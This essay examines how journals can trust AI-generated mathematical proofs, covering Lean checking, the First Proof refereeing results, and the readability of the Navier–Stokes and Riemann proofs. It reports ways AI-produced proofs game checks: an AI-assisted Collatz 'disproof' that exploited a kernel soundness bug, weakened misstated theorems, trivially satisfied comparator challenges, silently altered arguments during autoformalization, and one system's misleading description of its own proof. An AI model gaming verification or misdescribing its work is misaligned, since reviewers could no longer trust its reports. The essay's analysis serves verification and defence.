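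Tanswell and Berg think that having a person check the proof doesn't solve the problem. A referee's sense of where human authors go wrong is little help, because a model can make a mistake anywhere and will write the faulty step as fluently as the rest. As models improve, mistakes become rarer and it gets harder to stay alert for them. Tanswell and Berg call this arrangement a "reverse centaur", the writer Cory Doctorow's term, because the machine does the thinking and the human serves as its legs.

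They don't think computer checking closes the gap either. A language model may mistranslate a prose proof into Lean, and the kernel would then certify something other than the original proof. A person would have to check the translation, which would again make that person a reverse centaur.

This last step is the weakest. It applies to a prose proof that a model has translated into Lean, because a valid Lean version doesn't guarantee that the prose was right. But a model can also write its proof in Lean from the start, so that nothing in the proof needs translating. Lean defines addition explicitly, so the kernel would reject a proof that used quus on line 1,389, whatever went on inside the model. People still have to read the statement and its definitions, but that is often a short job and doesn't require endless vigilance. The argument therefore gives journals a good reason to be wary of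 AI-generated prose and a much weaker reason to doubt a Lean proof of a theorem that people stated themselves.

### Certainty, use and machine-written explanations

The proof of the Kepler conjecture is a problem for the view that formal correctness is incidental. The referees were almost certain that the proof was sound, yet Hales's group spent years removing the remaining doubt, which they wouldn't have done if mathematicians wanted only understanding.

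The Riemann hypothesis is even more awkward for this view. Weatherall and Wolfson wrote in February 2026 that mathematicians aren't justified in believing theorems because they have formal proofs. By the end of November, mathematicians were treating the Riemann hypothesis as a theorem because it had a formal proof, and nobody had any other kind. Weatherall and Wolfson could answer that Lean's authority comes from human mathematics, because logicians designed its rules to match reasoning that people already accepted. That is right about where the trust came from, but mathematicians now extend it to a theorem whose proof nobody has followed, so formal correctness can do more to justify belief than Weatherall and Wolfson's account suggests.

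People also don't always need to understand a theorem to use it. Weatherall and Wolfson admit that merely knowing a statement is true can help mathematicians prove others. DeMillo and Lipton reply that mathematicians already had many results that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and that dropping the "if" teaches them little. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) similarly suggests that if a machine had produced an opaque proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990, mathematicians would have known that the theorem was true but would still have had to discover everything that made Wiles's proof important.

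These replies are convincing about what mathematicians learn, but less convincing about someone who uses Miller's test for primes, for whom the whole benefit of a proof is that the test would no longer depend on an unproved hypothesis. The 1979 article also counted use among the things that make a theorem believable, so even a theorem with an unreadable proof can go through part of the social process.

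An AI system might also write the angle, the lemmas and the explanation. Weatherall and Wolfson consider this case, including Gowers's suggestion that a system could produce textbooks and lectures about its own theorems. They worry that a system trained on past mathematics would learn what mathematicians used to find interesting, and that its theorems would arise for the wrong reasons, outside the exchange in which one person's understanding leads another to ask a question. They call the text itself "essentially sterile" because the contribution to mathematics is whatever a reader does with it.

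One of their reviewers objected that a well-written AI-generated proof would be worth more than the work of a lone genius who never shares it. They agreed, and said that such a proof has value insofar as it engages mathematicians the way a colleague's work would. In saying so, they concede most of what a journal needs. A human's paper also contributes nothing to mathematics until somebody reads it, and journals have never asked for more than a text worth reading. So the view gives editors a strong reason to reject a bare Lean file, but little reason to reject a clear paper because a machine wrote it. Despite their scorn, DeMillo and Lipton would also accept a genuine insight from a machine once people had extracted, criticised and absorbed it.

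Lehalle's own paper is a small example of how human and machine work are already mixed. He says that he isn't an expert in the branches of logic he draws on, and that language models helped with most of the formal work behind his definitions of what machine-generated scripts fail to convey.

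## What a Lean check settles, and what anyone can repeat

A Lean check settles whether a paper's theorem is true only under several conditions. The theorem in the Lean file must match the one in the paper, and its definitions must be sound. The proof must be complete and rest on no extra assumptions. Lean's kernel must work properly, and someone other than the author should have run the check.

In November 2026 Buzzard turned these conditions into four questions on Xena, to be asked of any Lean code but especially of code that an AI system wrote. Does the Lean statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the theorem as stated? Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

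### When the Lean statement is the wrong one

Suppose a paper proves that two counts, a and b, never differ by more than 1. An obvious way to write that in Lean is a − b ≤ 1. But if a and b are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean's subtraction stops at zero. Subtracting one natural number from another has to give a natural number, and since −2 isn't one, Lean's answer to 3 − 5 is 0. Lean therefore accepts this line:

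```
example : (3 : ℕ) - 5 ≤ 1 := by decide
```

The tactic `decide` computes the left side as 0 and checks that 0 is at most 1. The line is true of Lean's subtraction, and would be even if the 5 were a million. But 3 and 5 differ by 2, so the claim the author intended is false for them. Written this way, the theorem establishes only that a is never more than one larger than b, which is half of what the paper claims. Switching to integers, which include negative numbers, and writing |a − b| ≤ 1 gives the right statement, which Lean rejects for 3 and 5.

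A misstatement that makes a theorem false shows up when somebody tries to prove it. On the Xena blog, Buzzard writes out Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean for all natural numbers a, b and c, deliberately overlooking that Lean counts 0 as a natural number. The statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as well-formed, but nobody can get a proof of it to compile. The subtraction slip, by contrast, makes the theorem weaker and easier to prove, so an AI system that searches for any proof Lean accepts will find one sooner.

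Reading a statement can also be a big job, because its meaning depends on the definitions it uses. Experts have carefully reviewed the definitions in Mathlib, but Mathlib doesn't yet define everything that research uses. One proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Clay problems, needs more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib.

By November Axiom Math had a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The statement takes only a few lines, but it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in Tau Ceti, an AI-written library. These include definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 that fit into none of the regular families. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable, since leaving a group off the list would make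 the theorem false, and then no proof would compile. But if the theorem is only that every finite simple group is on the list, an entry that doesn't belong there wouldn't break the proof and might go unnoticed.

Some Lean files don't contain the paper's main theorem. According to Xena, this is true of about 38 of the 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard's impression is that it published before some of the formal proofs were ready. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960. Its Lean file proves Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement but not the headline result.

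OpenAI did something similar in December with six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture is that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the same smooth structure, so that calculus works the same way on both. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof that one space is a counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The papers also claim that infinitely many such spaces exist, and someone who heard that Lean had checked the result could easily assume it had checked this claim too.

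A small audit gives some idea of how common such gaps are. AI agents write the website Artificial Wasteland, and after Buzzard's post they used his questions to check the 26 Lean files that their pages cite. *The Footprint Moved* reports that six kernels accepted every file, but that thirteen statements on the site claimed more than the files proved. Some pages, for example, referred to integers where the file covered only natural numbers. The files are short, none uses Mathlib, and the agents audited their own work, so the proportion may be quite different for research papers. Still, all the problems with what the files proved came from matching the prose to the formal statements, which Lean can't check.

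### Compiling somebody else's code

Buzzard would make no claims about Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem until he had seen it compile. He ran it in a *sandbox*, a sealed-off part of the computer, because Lean tactics are programs and a hostile one could delete files. It could also tamper with Lean itself, and Lean's developers warn in the Lean Language Reference that no later check on that machine could be trusted.

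Two of the 26 files at Artificial Wasteland had stopped compiling under newer releases of Lean, though nobody had edited them. Only one of the site's 25 sets of instructions specified which release to use. Lean's developers release a new version roughly every month, so a journal that wants readers to be able to repeat a check in ten years has to record the exact versions of Lean and Mathlib used for it.

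### Unfinished steps, extra axioms and trick answers

Lean has a keyword, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof, so people can outline a long argument and fill in the parts later. When a proof is complete, the editor shows blue check marks beside the theorem. But the Lean Language Reference explains that the check marks also appear when the theorem depends on an earlier lemma whose proof is only `sorry`.

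The command `#print axioms` finds such gaps by listing every assumption a theorem ultimately rests on. Three axioms are standard. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, another is a form of the axiom of choice, and the third lets mathematicians treat related objects as the same, as with 14:00 and 2:00 on a 12-hour clock. If the list includes `sorryAx`, a step is missing. Any other name means somebody has added an assumption. An author could declare a paper's hardest lemma to be an axiom, and Lean would accept everything built on it. An axiom with `_native` in its name means the proof relies on Lean's compiler having done a calculation correctly, outside the kernel.

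A file with a clean list of axioms can still change Lean's notation so that a theorem looks like the right one but means something else. Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator for proofs that might be deceptive, including any AI-generated proof that nobody has reviewed. Someone trustworthy first writes a *challenge* file, which contains the theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof. The AI system supplies a *solution* file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox and checks that the two statements match exactly, including every definition they use. It then compares the axioms with a permitted list and runs the proof through the kernel again.

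Comparator can't help if the challenge is badly posed. Lean's *Comparator* describes a challenge that asks for a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, where the person who set it wants the answer "true" or "false". A solver can fill in the Riemann hypothesis itself, prove that it is equivalent to itself, and pass every automatic test. Lean's developers therefore want an additional check, by a person if necessary, whenever a challenge leaves a definition open.

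### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Buzzard's question about bugs in the kernel had become urgent that summer. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with help from AI, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The proof had no `sorry` in it, and Lean's kernel accepted it.

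But the proof was worthless. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that it exploited a *soundness bug*, a mistake that lets the kernel accept a proof of something false. In Lean, as in ordinary logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so one such bug is enough to "prove" the Riemann hypothesis, its negation, or 1 = 2.

This bug concerned data types that contain other data types, such as a tree that holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel builds an auxiliary version of such a definition and checks that. If the definition had a parameter that the data never used, the parameter disappeared from the auxiliary version and the kernel never checked it, so a nonsensical term there could go undetected. The commands people normally use to write definitions do check this parameter, so triggering the bug required a program that sent the definition straight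 to the kernel.

Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour and released a patched version that day. De Moura published his account on 1 August. According to the release note, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) in the Lean Language Reference, the bug was exploitable even when people used comparator.

De Moura doesn't name any published result that the bug invalidated. It would be surprising if there were one, since an author writing a proof in the usual way could not have triggered the bug by accident. Anyone worried about a particular proof could rerun it on the repaired kernel, which is much easier than rereading the papers that relied on a well-known lemma after it turns out to be false.

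More worryingly, a second kernel also accepted the false proof. Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently in the programming language Rust, did check the spot that Lean's kernel skipped. But the version that accepted the proof was a week old and had an unrelated bug that happened to let the nonsensical term through. Kumar believes this was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen a report of nanoda's bug. De Moura concludes that independent kernels still work, because the false proof needed two different bugs to get through, but that people need up-to-date versions of both kernels.

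Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, had drawn the opposite conclusion two days earlier. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared running one to towing a spare car that won't start when the first one breaks down. De Moura has some evidence on the other side. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used a cybersecurity AI system to search Lean's kernel for further mistakes, and nanoda caught every one he found. Those mistakes came from a deliberate search, not from submitted proofs, but the result suggests that a second kernel would stop most attacks.

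The Lean Language Reference's release note for 14 September, *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), lists fixes for three more soundness issues that AI testing had uncovered. That month, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) showed a tiny, absurd proof of the theorem with blue check marks beside it. The bug was outside the kernel, in a function that extracts pieces of text, and Lean's developers have fixed it too.

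They have also added kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a single command that runs a proof through the official kernel and four others. One of these, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a contradiction, provided that the set theory behind the proof is consistent. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The official kernel checked con-leche's proof, so con-leche isn't a completely independent check, but it is still much harder to get a false proof past two kernels built in such different ways.

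Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that people used con-leche to recheck the proof of the Riemann hypothesis when Alpöge released it in November. He has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. Proof size may turn out to be a bigger problem than cheating. In October de Moura wrote that the current way of running the extra kernels doesn't scale to the largest projects, one of which had passed 50 million lines.

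Even a perfect kernel would be no use if Lean's logic were inconsistent. That logic needs its own justification because it isn't the set theory that most mathematicians regard as their foundation. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves that, for statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, Lean can establish exactly what set theory can establish with the added assumption that there are infinitely many infinities of a certain enormous kind. Set theorists have worked with assumptions like this for decades without finding a contradiction, so a referee has far more reason to worry about the theorem's statement than about Lean's logic.

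### The prose beside the Lean code

Tanswell and Berg's worry that the kernel may certify something other than the written proof matters to journals because they print the written proof. AI systems often produce the Lean version by translating a written proof, a process called autoformalization, which has become very fast. Hales (2026) notes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days, whereas his own group spent years on a much shorter formal proof of the Kepler conjecture.

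Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) distinguish two tasks called autoformalization in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*. In the first, the system gets a correct formal statement and a draft proof, and succeeds if Lean accepts any proof of that statement. In the second, it has to translate the whole text so that every definition and step keeps its meaning. A system can do the first, easier task by changing the argument wherever the draft doesn't work, without flagging the change, which leaves the mistake in the prose. Bastounis and colleagues find that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations doesn't correspond to the proof in its paper.

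They also prove that no program could resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. They show that this is harder than the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop, which no program can solve. The result doesn't prevent a person or an AI system from translating a particular paper faithfully, just as people can easily see that many particular programs will stop.

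The mismatch they found matters more to an editor, because a referee who skips the written argument once Lean has accepted the theorem may approve a text nobody has checked.

OpenAI's October papers show that errors can get through when a prose proof has no formal version. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew the three papers for errors less than 24 hours after releasing them. None of the three came with Lean code, and Buzzard, writing on Xena, attributes the withdrawals to a sign error. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that another 14 proofs had needed repairs by 10 October, which they consider normal for mathematics at the frontier.

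One withdrawal does not show that Lean protected the other papers. About 45% of them came with some Lean code, so a single sign error was more likely than not to turn up in a paper without any, even if Lean made no difference. Showing a difference would take many more withdrawals. The papers with Lean code had also not yet passed Buzzard's tests. Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later Buzzard said that people had still not run the tests systematically, although he had no reason to think any of them would fail.

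### Repeating the check and repeating the discovery

Anyone with the public Lean files and a powerful enough computer can repeat OpenAI's checks, but people outside the company can't repeat the discoveries, which OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes to an internal model. Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI released its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. Even with the model and all the prompts, people should expect to fail often, since OpenAI reported results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried.

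The evidence for a theorem is in its proof, so a journal needs a check that others can repeat, but it doesn't need the discovery to be repeatable. Journals have never required that of human authors. In a drug trial, a process that others couldn't repeat would be a serious fault, because the evidence comes from the trial itself.

That changes if the paper also makes claims about the AI system. OpenAI says its model used an average of three hours of computing per result, and Lean code cannot confirm that figure. An editor could ask authors to leave such claims out or attribute them clearly to the company.

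How a theorem was discovered can still matter to a journal for reasons other than whether it is true. Without the prompts, outsiders can't tell whether a person supplied the decisive idea, so they can't assign credit properly. Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, want authors to disclose how they used AI at each stage, from choosing the question to writing the paper. They don't want authors to estimate what percentage of a result is human, because measuring by time spent, steps written or ideas contributed would give different percentages.

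Tian and Narayanan also propose that authors state how the work was checked. For the reasoning, authors would say whether all of it has been checked by themselves or their collaborators, by an independent expert, by a proof assistant, or by nobody. They would report the checking of calculations separately, because a correct calculation doesn't establish the theorem if nobody has checked the argument connecting the two. Except in unusual circumstances, a theorem would be published only if qualified people or a proof assistant had checked all the essential reasoning. Most journals could adopt this scheme without changing anything else, and readers would learn much more from it than from the phrase "checked in Lean".

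Tian and Narayanan add that "reproducibility alone is insufficient", because readers also need the ideas in a form they can use. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), an essay on the blog Proofs and Prompts. Friedman would not claim to know that OpenAI's theorems are true without studying them personally.

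By this standard mathematicians know rather little, since they regularly cite theorems whose proofs they have never read. A Lean check is also easier to test than a referee's judgment, because anyone can rerun it. But Friedman is right that repeating the check gives the same verdict each time without anyone new reading the proof. A second referee who works through the proof might notice that the method also solves another problem, or that the theorem needs only half its assumptions. For a journal that wants such observations, a Lean check can replace only the part of the referee's work that concerns correctness.

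## Whether people can understand and explain AI-generated proofs

Rerunning a Lean check doesn't explain how a proof works, so finding out whether people can understand AI-generated proofs requires having people read them. Most of the evidence comes from famous theorems that AI companies chose to announce. The main exception is First Proof, a project run by four mathematicians, which gives AI systems unpublished research problems and has experts referee every answer, including the bad ones.

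### What referees thought of 39 solutions

For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) asked mathematicians for problems from their own research. The contributors had solved each problem in at most eight pages and had never put the solutions online, so AI systems couldn't look them up. The organizers tried the candidates on several public models and dropped two that turned out to follow easily from known results. The final ten therefore lean toward problems that AI systems can't solve quickly.

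The organizers ran four systems themselves, giving each one 24 hours and no human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, working from a single prompt. The others were *harnesses*, programs that call a company's model many times and combine or check its answers. A team based mainly at ETH Zurich and Aarhus built ProofCouncil, and groups at UCLA and Princeton built the Moonshot Harness and Momus.

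Thirty experts met at Harvard in June 2026 to grade the solutions, which carried animal names such as Ocelot and Badger to hide which system had written them. Two or three experts refereed each solution, and they could rate it essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. A gap called for only minor revisions if the referees judged that a mathematician in the field could fix it without anyone needing to review the fix. A correct and comprehensible solution could not be graded below minor revisions, however badly it was written.

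| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil has only nine grades because it lost one solution to server errors at OpenAI. The top two grades counted as passes, and 17 of the 39 solutions passed. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced passing solutions to as many problems as the UCLA system, at about a fortieth of the price.

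A pass didn't mean the solution was ready for a journal. One problem asked whether every space in a certain family, built from diagrams of crossing arcs, can be shrunk to a point. All four systems correctly answered no and gave a counterexample, and all four passed. But the referees agreed that the UCLA system's solution would not meet publication standards. It was far too long, and it relied on the word "admissible" without defining it.

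ProofCouncil's solution to the same problem was much clearer. It showed that its example has the shape of a sphere's surface, which can't shrink to a point without tearing. The other systems calculated algebraic quantities that detect holes in a space. Both methods are correct, but someone who knows that the space is a sphere can see the answer at once. One referee thought most topologists would choose ProofCouncil's approach. Its solution also proved more than the others did.

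Even a solution graded essentially flawless could be hard to learn from. Two systems earned that grade on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points, and the referees were sure that both proofs were right. But one referee found the UCLA system's technical arguments so tangled and unmotivated that they were difficult to check line by line. Another described ChatGPT's version as the known human strategy "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out".

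Abouzaid and colleagues report that the systems spelled out the routine parts in meticulous detail but hurried over the hardest steps, a pattern Tao had also noticed. One solution explained that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. On another problem, ChatGPT wrote lucidly about the easy material but gave one vague paragraph in place of the crucial step. Geometry and topology solutions lacked the figures that readers in those fields rely on.

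Sometimes the explanation was less accurate than the proof. ProofCouncil solved a problem in mathematical logic, but partway through the proof it described its strategy in a way that a referee called "at best misleading and at worst simply a false description". The referee didn't consider this serious because the details were correct. It would be serious for a reader who wanted only the main idea, because they would misunderstand how the proof works.

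But the referees thought ChatGPT's solution to the same logic problem had the best exposition of the four, perhaps slightly better than a typical human's.

These were favourable conditions for understanding a proof. The solutions were at most 12 pages long, and the referees met in one place for two days and could ask one another to clarify the mathematics, whereas a journal's referee usually works alone. The project's earlier, informal batch had no official referees, and its organizers found some of the submitted solutions nearly impossible to check, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences.

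By October 2026, the mathematics in AI-generated proofs had improved more than the writing. In a third batch, experts gave separate scores for correctness, exposition and crediting earlier work. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) explains that scores ran from −1 to 1 and that a solution counted as correct at 0.5 or above. First Proof (2026) announced that ProofCouncil had solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888, while OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, had solved seven on its own for $36. The other three systems solved four, three and none.

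But a third of ProofCouncil's answers received a negative average score for exposition. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that four others received full marks for exposition, so the best system wrote very well on some problems and badly on others. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), ProofCouncil now used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Evidently none of them guaranteed a readable result. The problems and scoring had changed since June, so we can't measure progress exactly by comparing the two batches.

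### Examples that people can test

First Proof's short solutions are easy to read compared with some of the proofs that made headlines in 2026. Gamburd ranks proofs on a staircase by how much of them a person has followed, from arguments that someone can grasp as a whole at the bottom to certificates that nobody has read at the top.

Alpöge and Claude's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture belongs near the bottom because mathematicians can now explain it. Before Tao's reconstruction, they could only check it.

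Counterexamples help readers because they give them only one object to test, whereas a general theorem may cover infinitely many cases. They also seem to suit AI systems. Gamburd reports that in August 2026 Timothy Gowers observed that AI's successes had mostly been counterexamples, found by exploring many paths that people would have considered unpromising. Gowers said that a proof whose method is surprising at first but natural in hindsight would be a more impressive achievement. Counterexamples have since become a minority. Leech and colleagues count 78 among the 372 results that OpenAI released in October, or 21%.

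Checking a single object can also require a proof. The invariant subspace problem concerns operators, which are linear rules for moving vectors. A rotation of three-dimensional space moves most vectors but keeps its own axis in place, so the axis is an invariant subspace. The problem asks whether every reasonable operator on a certain infinite-dimensional space has an invariant subspace other than the zero vector alone and the whole space. In December 2026 Anthropic posted a paper, signed by Claude, that constructs an operator with no others. No calculation can check the infinitely many candidates one by one, so the reader has to follow a proof that rules them all out. The paper is five pages long, so a specialist referee could work through it in the ordinary way, although short proofs can be very dense.

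### The Komlós conjecture, explained several times

The Komlós conjecture is a general theorem whose proof shows how quickly a technical argument can become readable when enough people want to read it.

Given any collection of vectors, each of length at most 1, we can put a plus or minus sign in front of each one and add them up. A hundred copies of (1, 0) add up to (100, 0) if every sign is plus, but to (0, 0) if half are minus. The conjecture is that some choice of signs always keeps every coordinate of the total within a fixed limit, no matter how many vectors or coordinates there are.

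*Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026) recounts how a proof released by Guo, Fang and Lu, and apparently found by AI, was later simplified. The proof was technical and used heavy machinery. It gave a bound of about 7.5, which Akbas and Sra lowered to about 6.9 with another AI-assisted proof. Much of the machinery turned out to be needed only to get a good bound, and a blog published a simpler version by Bandeira that does without it and proves only that some fixed bound exists.

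Karingula and Lovett found an elementary proof, which *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* explains to a wider readership. Bansal explained a third, algorithmic approach and emphasized how it differed from earlier attempts.

All this had happened by November 2026. It is what Tao means by digestion, and it showed things that a checked proof alone would not have, such as which tools the theorem needs. AI may have helped with some of the later work, so the case doesn't show that people did the digesting unaided. It does suggest that a first proof that is hard to understand can later be made clearer.

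### Reading OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof was much harder to understand. Like the Jacobian result, it depends on one example, a fluid flow that breaks down. But showing that the example works took 166 pages, and the Lean version has 616,000 lines. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), some 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours.

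Two weeks after the announcement, James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University called it "a terribly written paper". Neither was neutral, since Maynard had signed the Fields medallists' protest and Buckmaster had been working on a rival solution. But Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown, who uses AI in research, complained more specifically that the paper didn't explain which parts were important and which were routine, or how its ideas might be used elsewhere. He thought it could help the field after "some serious re-writing". Gamburd wrote that month that nobody had publicly claimed to have read all of it.

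By November, Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University in Shanghai had worked through the argument, and they wrote a two-part account of it. In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026), they say they aim only to make the proof readable and claim no original mathematics. They divided the work so that a reader can take the flow built in Part I for granted and start with Part II.

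The proof starts with a swirling flow that collapses toward a point, with its speed growing without limit as time approaches 1. This flow doesn't satisfy the Navier–Stokes equations by itself because it lacks some of the momentum transfer they require. An outside force could make up the difference only by becoming infinite too, but the problem requires the force to stay smooth.

The proof supplies the missing transfer with *pulses*, which are small, rapidly oscillating flows. A pulse's main velocity points one way as often as the other, so it averages to zero. But the momentum a pulse transfers depends on products of velocities, which needn't average to zero. Similarly, cos x averages to 0 over a full cycle, while cos² x is never negative and averages to 1/2.

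Tripling a pulse's strength multiplies its momentum transfer by nine, and reversing its sign leaves the transfer unchanged. So each kind of pulse can only add transfer in one fixed direction, never subtract it. Two kinds of pulse together can supply any missing transfer whose direction lies between theirs. The swirling flow must therefore be designed so that the direction of its missing transfer always lies in that range.

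The swirling flow amplifies each pulse, then viscosity damps it, which keeps the pulse confined to a small region for a short time. The pulses cancel the main error but leave smaller errors. Further rounds of correction reduce the smaller errors until the remaining force is smooth, even at the moment of breakdown.

An outline like this answers much of Gómez-Serrano's complaint, since it separates the central idea from the long estimates that support it. On 27 November, in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, Lei and Ren (2026) took the harder step of changing the construction. They redesigned the outer part of the swirling flow, which let them drop several stages of the original, and replaced the rounds of pulse corrections with a single equation for all the corrections.

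A simple sum shows the idea behind that last change. Adding 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … term by term gets closer to 2 but never finishes. If x is the whole sum, then x = 1 + x/2, because everything after the first term is half of the original sum. Solving this equation gives x = 2 directly. Lei and Ren proved that their much more complicated equation for the corrections also has a solution close enough to the point of breakdown.

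The original construction starts with fluid at rest. Their proof also shows that a variant starting with moving fluid breaks down under an arbitrarily small force. They identify two ideas they kept from OpenAI, including the use of two kinds of pulse to match the missing transfer. People who could only paraphrase a proof would struggle to rebuild it like this, so the new proof is good evidence that at least two mathematicians now understand how the argument works. But this took specialists eleven weeks, and the simplified proof is still more than 110 pages long.

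### Half an hour on the telephone

Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on the same problem for almost a year. In August 2026 they used a related construction to extend a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed with pencil and paper. Buckmaster explained the main ideas to Tao in a half-hour telephone call. Gamburd quotes Tao as finding the call "a refreshing change" from communicating through AI.

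*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) summarizes Buckmaster's statement that he and Alpöge used Claude and Codex extensively throughout, so AI use doesn't explain the difference between their work and OpenAI's proof. Buckmaster also told NPR that their paper, which they rushed out when OpenAI announced its result, was not very well written, although its introduction contained the key ideas. But they had a person who had spent a year on the problem and knew which ideas mattered. When OpenAI published, apparently nobody could have said which ideas mattered in its proof.

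Tao is not a typical listener, and a half-hour call is long enough to convey a strategy but far too short to check it. The call also doesn't show whether the written proof is readable. Still, it comes close to the expert-level talk that Tao wants authors to be able to give, and it suggests that authors who rely heavily on AI can meet that standard if they have done enough of the thinking themselves.

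### Seventeen million lines

In September, Gamburd predicted proofs so intricate that no human mind could fathom them in a lifetime. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which appeared two months later, is such a proof. Alpöge's Lean file has 17 million lines, and reading it at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would take almost 24 years.

But the length of a Lean file is a poor guide to how hard a proof is to understand, because the file includes every routine step, and experts don't have to read most of them. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would take the same reader 18 years, but number theorists understand Wiles's proof well because he wrote it for people, and others spent decades explaining it before any computer checked it.

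The main difficulty with the Riemann hypothesis is that there was no human account of the proof to begin with. Rubinstein's guide has started to supply one. The thirteen hypotheses it leaves unproved are already a kind of outline, since a reader can ask what each is for. But nobody can give a full talk on the proof until someone explains why the thirteen are true, and it is too early to tell whether that will take months or years.

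### Turning formal proofs back into prose

Rubinstein's guide is also the best example so far of AI helping to translate a large Lean proof into something readable, and it is impressive as a first draft. But a single guide by an expert doesn't show how well such tools would work for an author who lacks Rubinstein's knowledge and can't tell when an explanation is wrong.

Lean cannot detect a bad explanation of a proof, and it can take a specialist to notice one. ProofCouncil, for example, gave a misleading overview of its own correct proof, and it took a specialist to notice.

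Software might help people compare different proofs of the same result. *ProofDiff* (2026) presents a tool that compares two AI-generated informal proofs argument by argument. One of its test pairs concerns the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which states that the dot product u·v of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. One proof uses the fact that |u + tv|² is never negative for any number t. This expression is a quadratic in t, and the condition for it never to go below zero is the inequality. The other proof scales both vectors to length 1. Then |u − v|², which can't be negative, equals 2 − 2(u·v), so u·v is at most 1.

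In another pair, GPT-5.6 Sol shortened a detailed proof by Claude, with instructions to keep it complete. That kind of comparison could help an editor see whether a more readable version had lost a step or switched to a different argument. But the test pairs are textbook theorems that mathematicians already understand. The tool also compares prose only with prose, so an editor couldn't use it to check whether a paper matches its Lean file.

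A deeper obstacle may be how companies train their systems. Gamburd argues that nothing in the training favors readable proofs over unreadable ones, because the main reward is the proof checker's verdict. Tao expects exposition to improve considerably but thinks it is a fuzzier target than correctness. ProofCouncil's full marks on four problems show that current systems can write clearly. First Proof's separate scores for exposition might give companies a reason to make their systems do so more often.

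### Which proofs find readers

Every famous case here is a success that somebody chose to publicize. Tao warns that much of the public evidence about AI's abilities has this bias because failures are not announced. For instance, OpenAI's October release covers fewer than a tenth of the problems the company tried. OpenAI says it fully solved 63% of the problems it reported on and proved special cases of another 27%.

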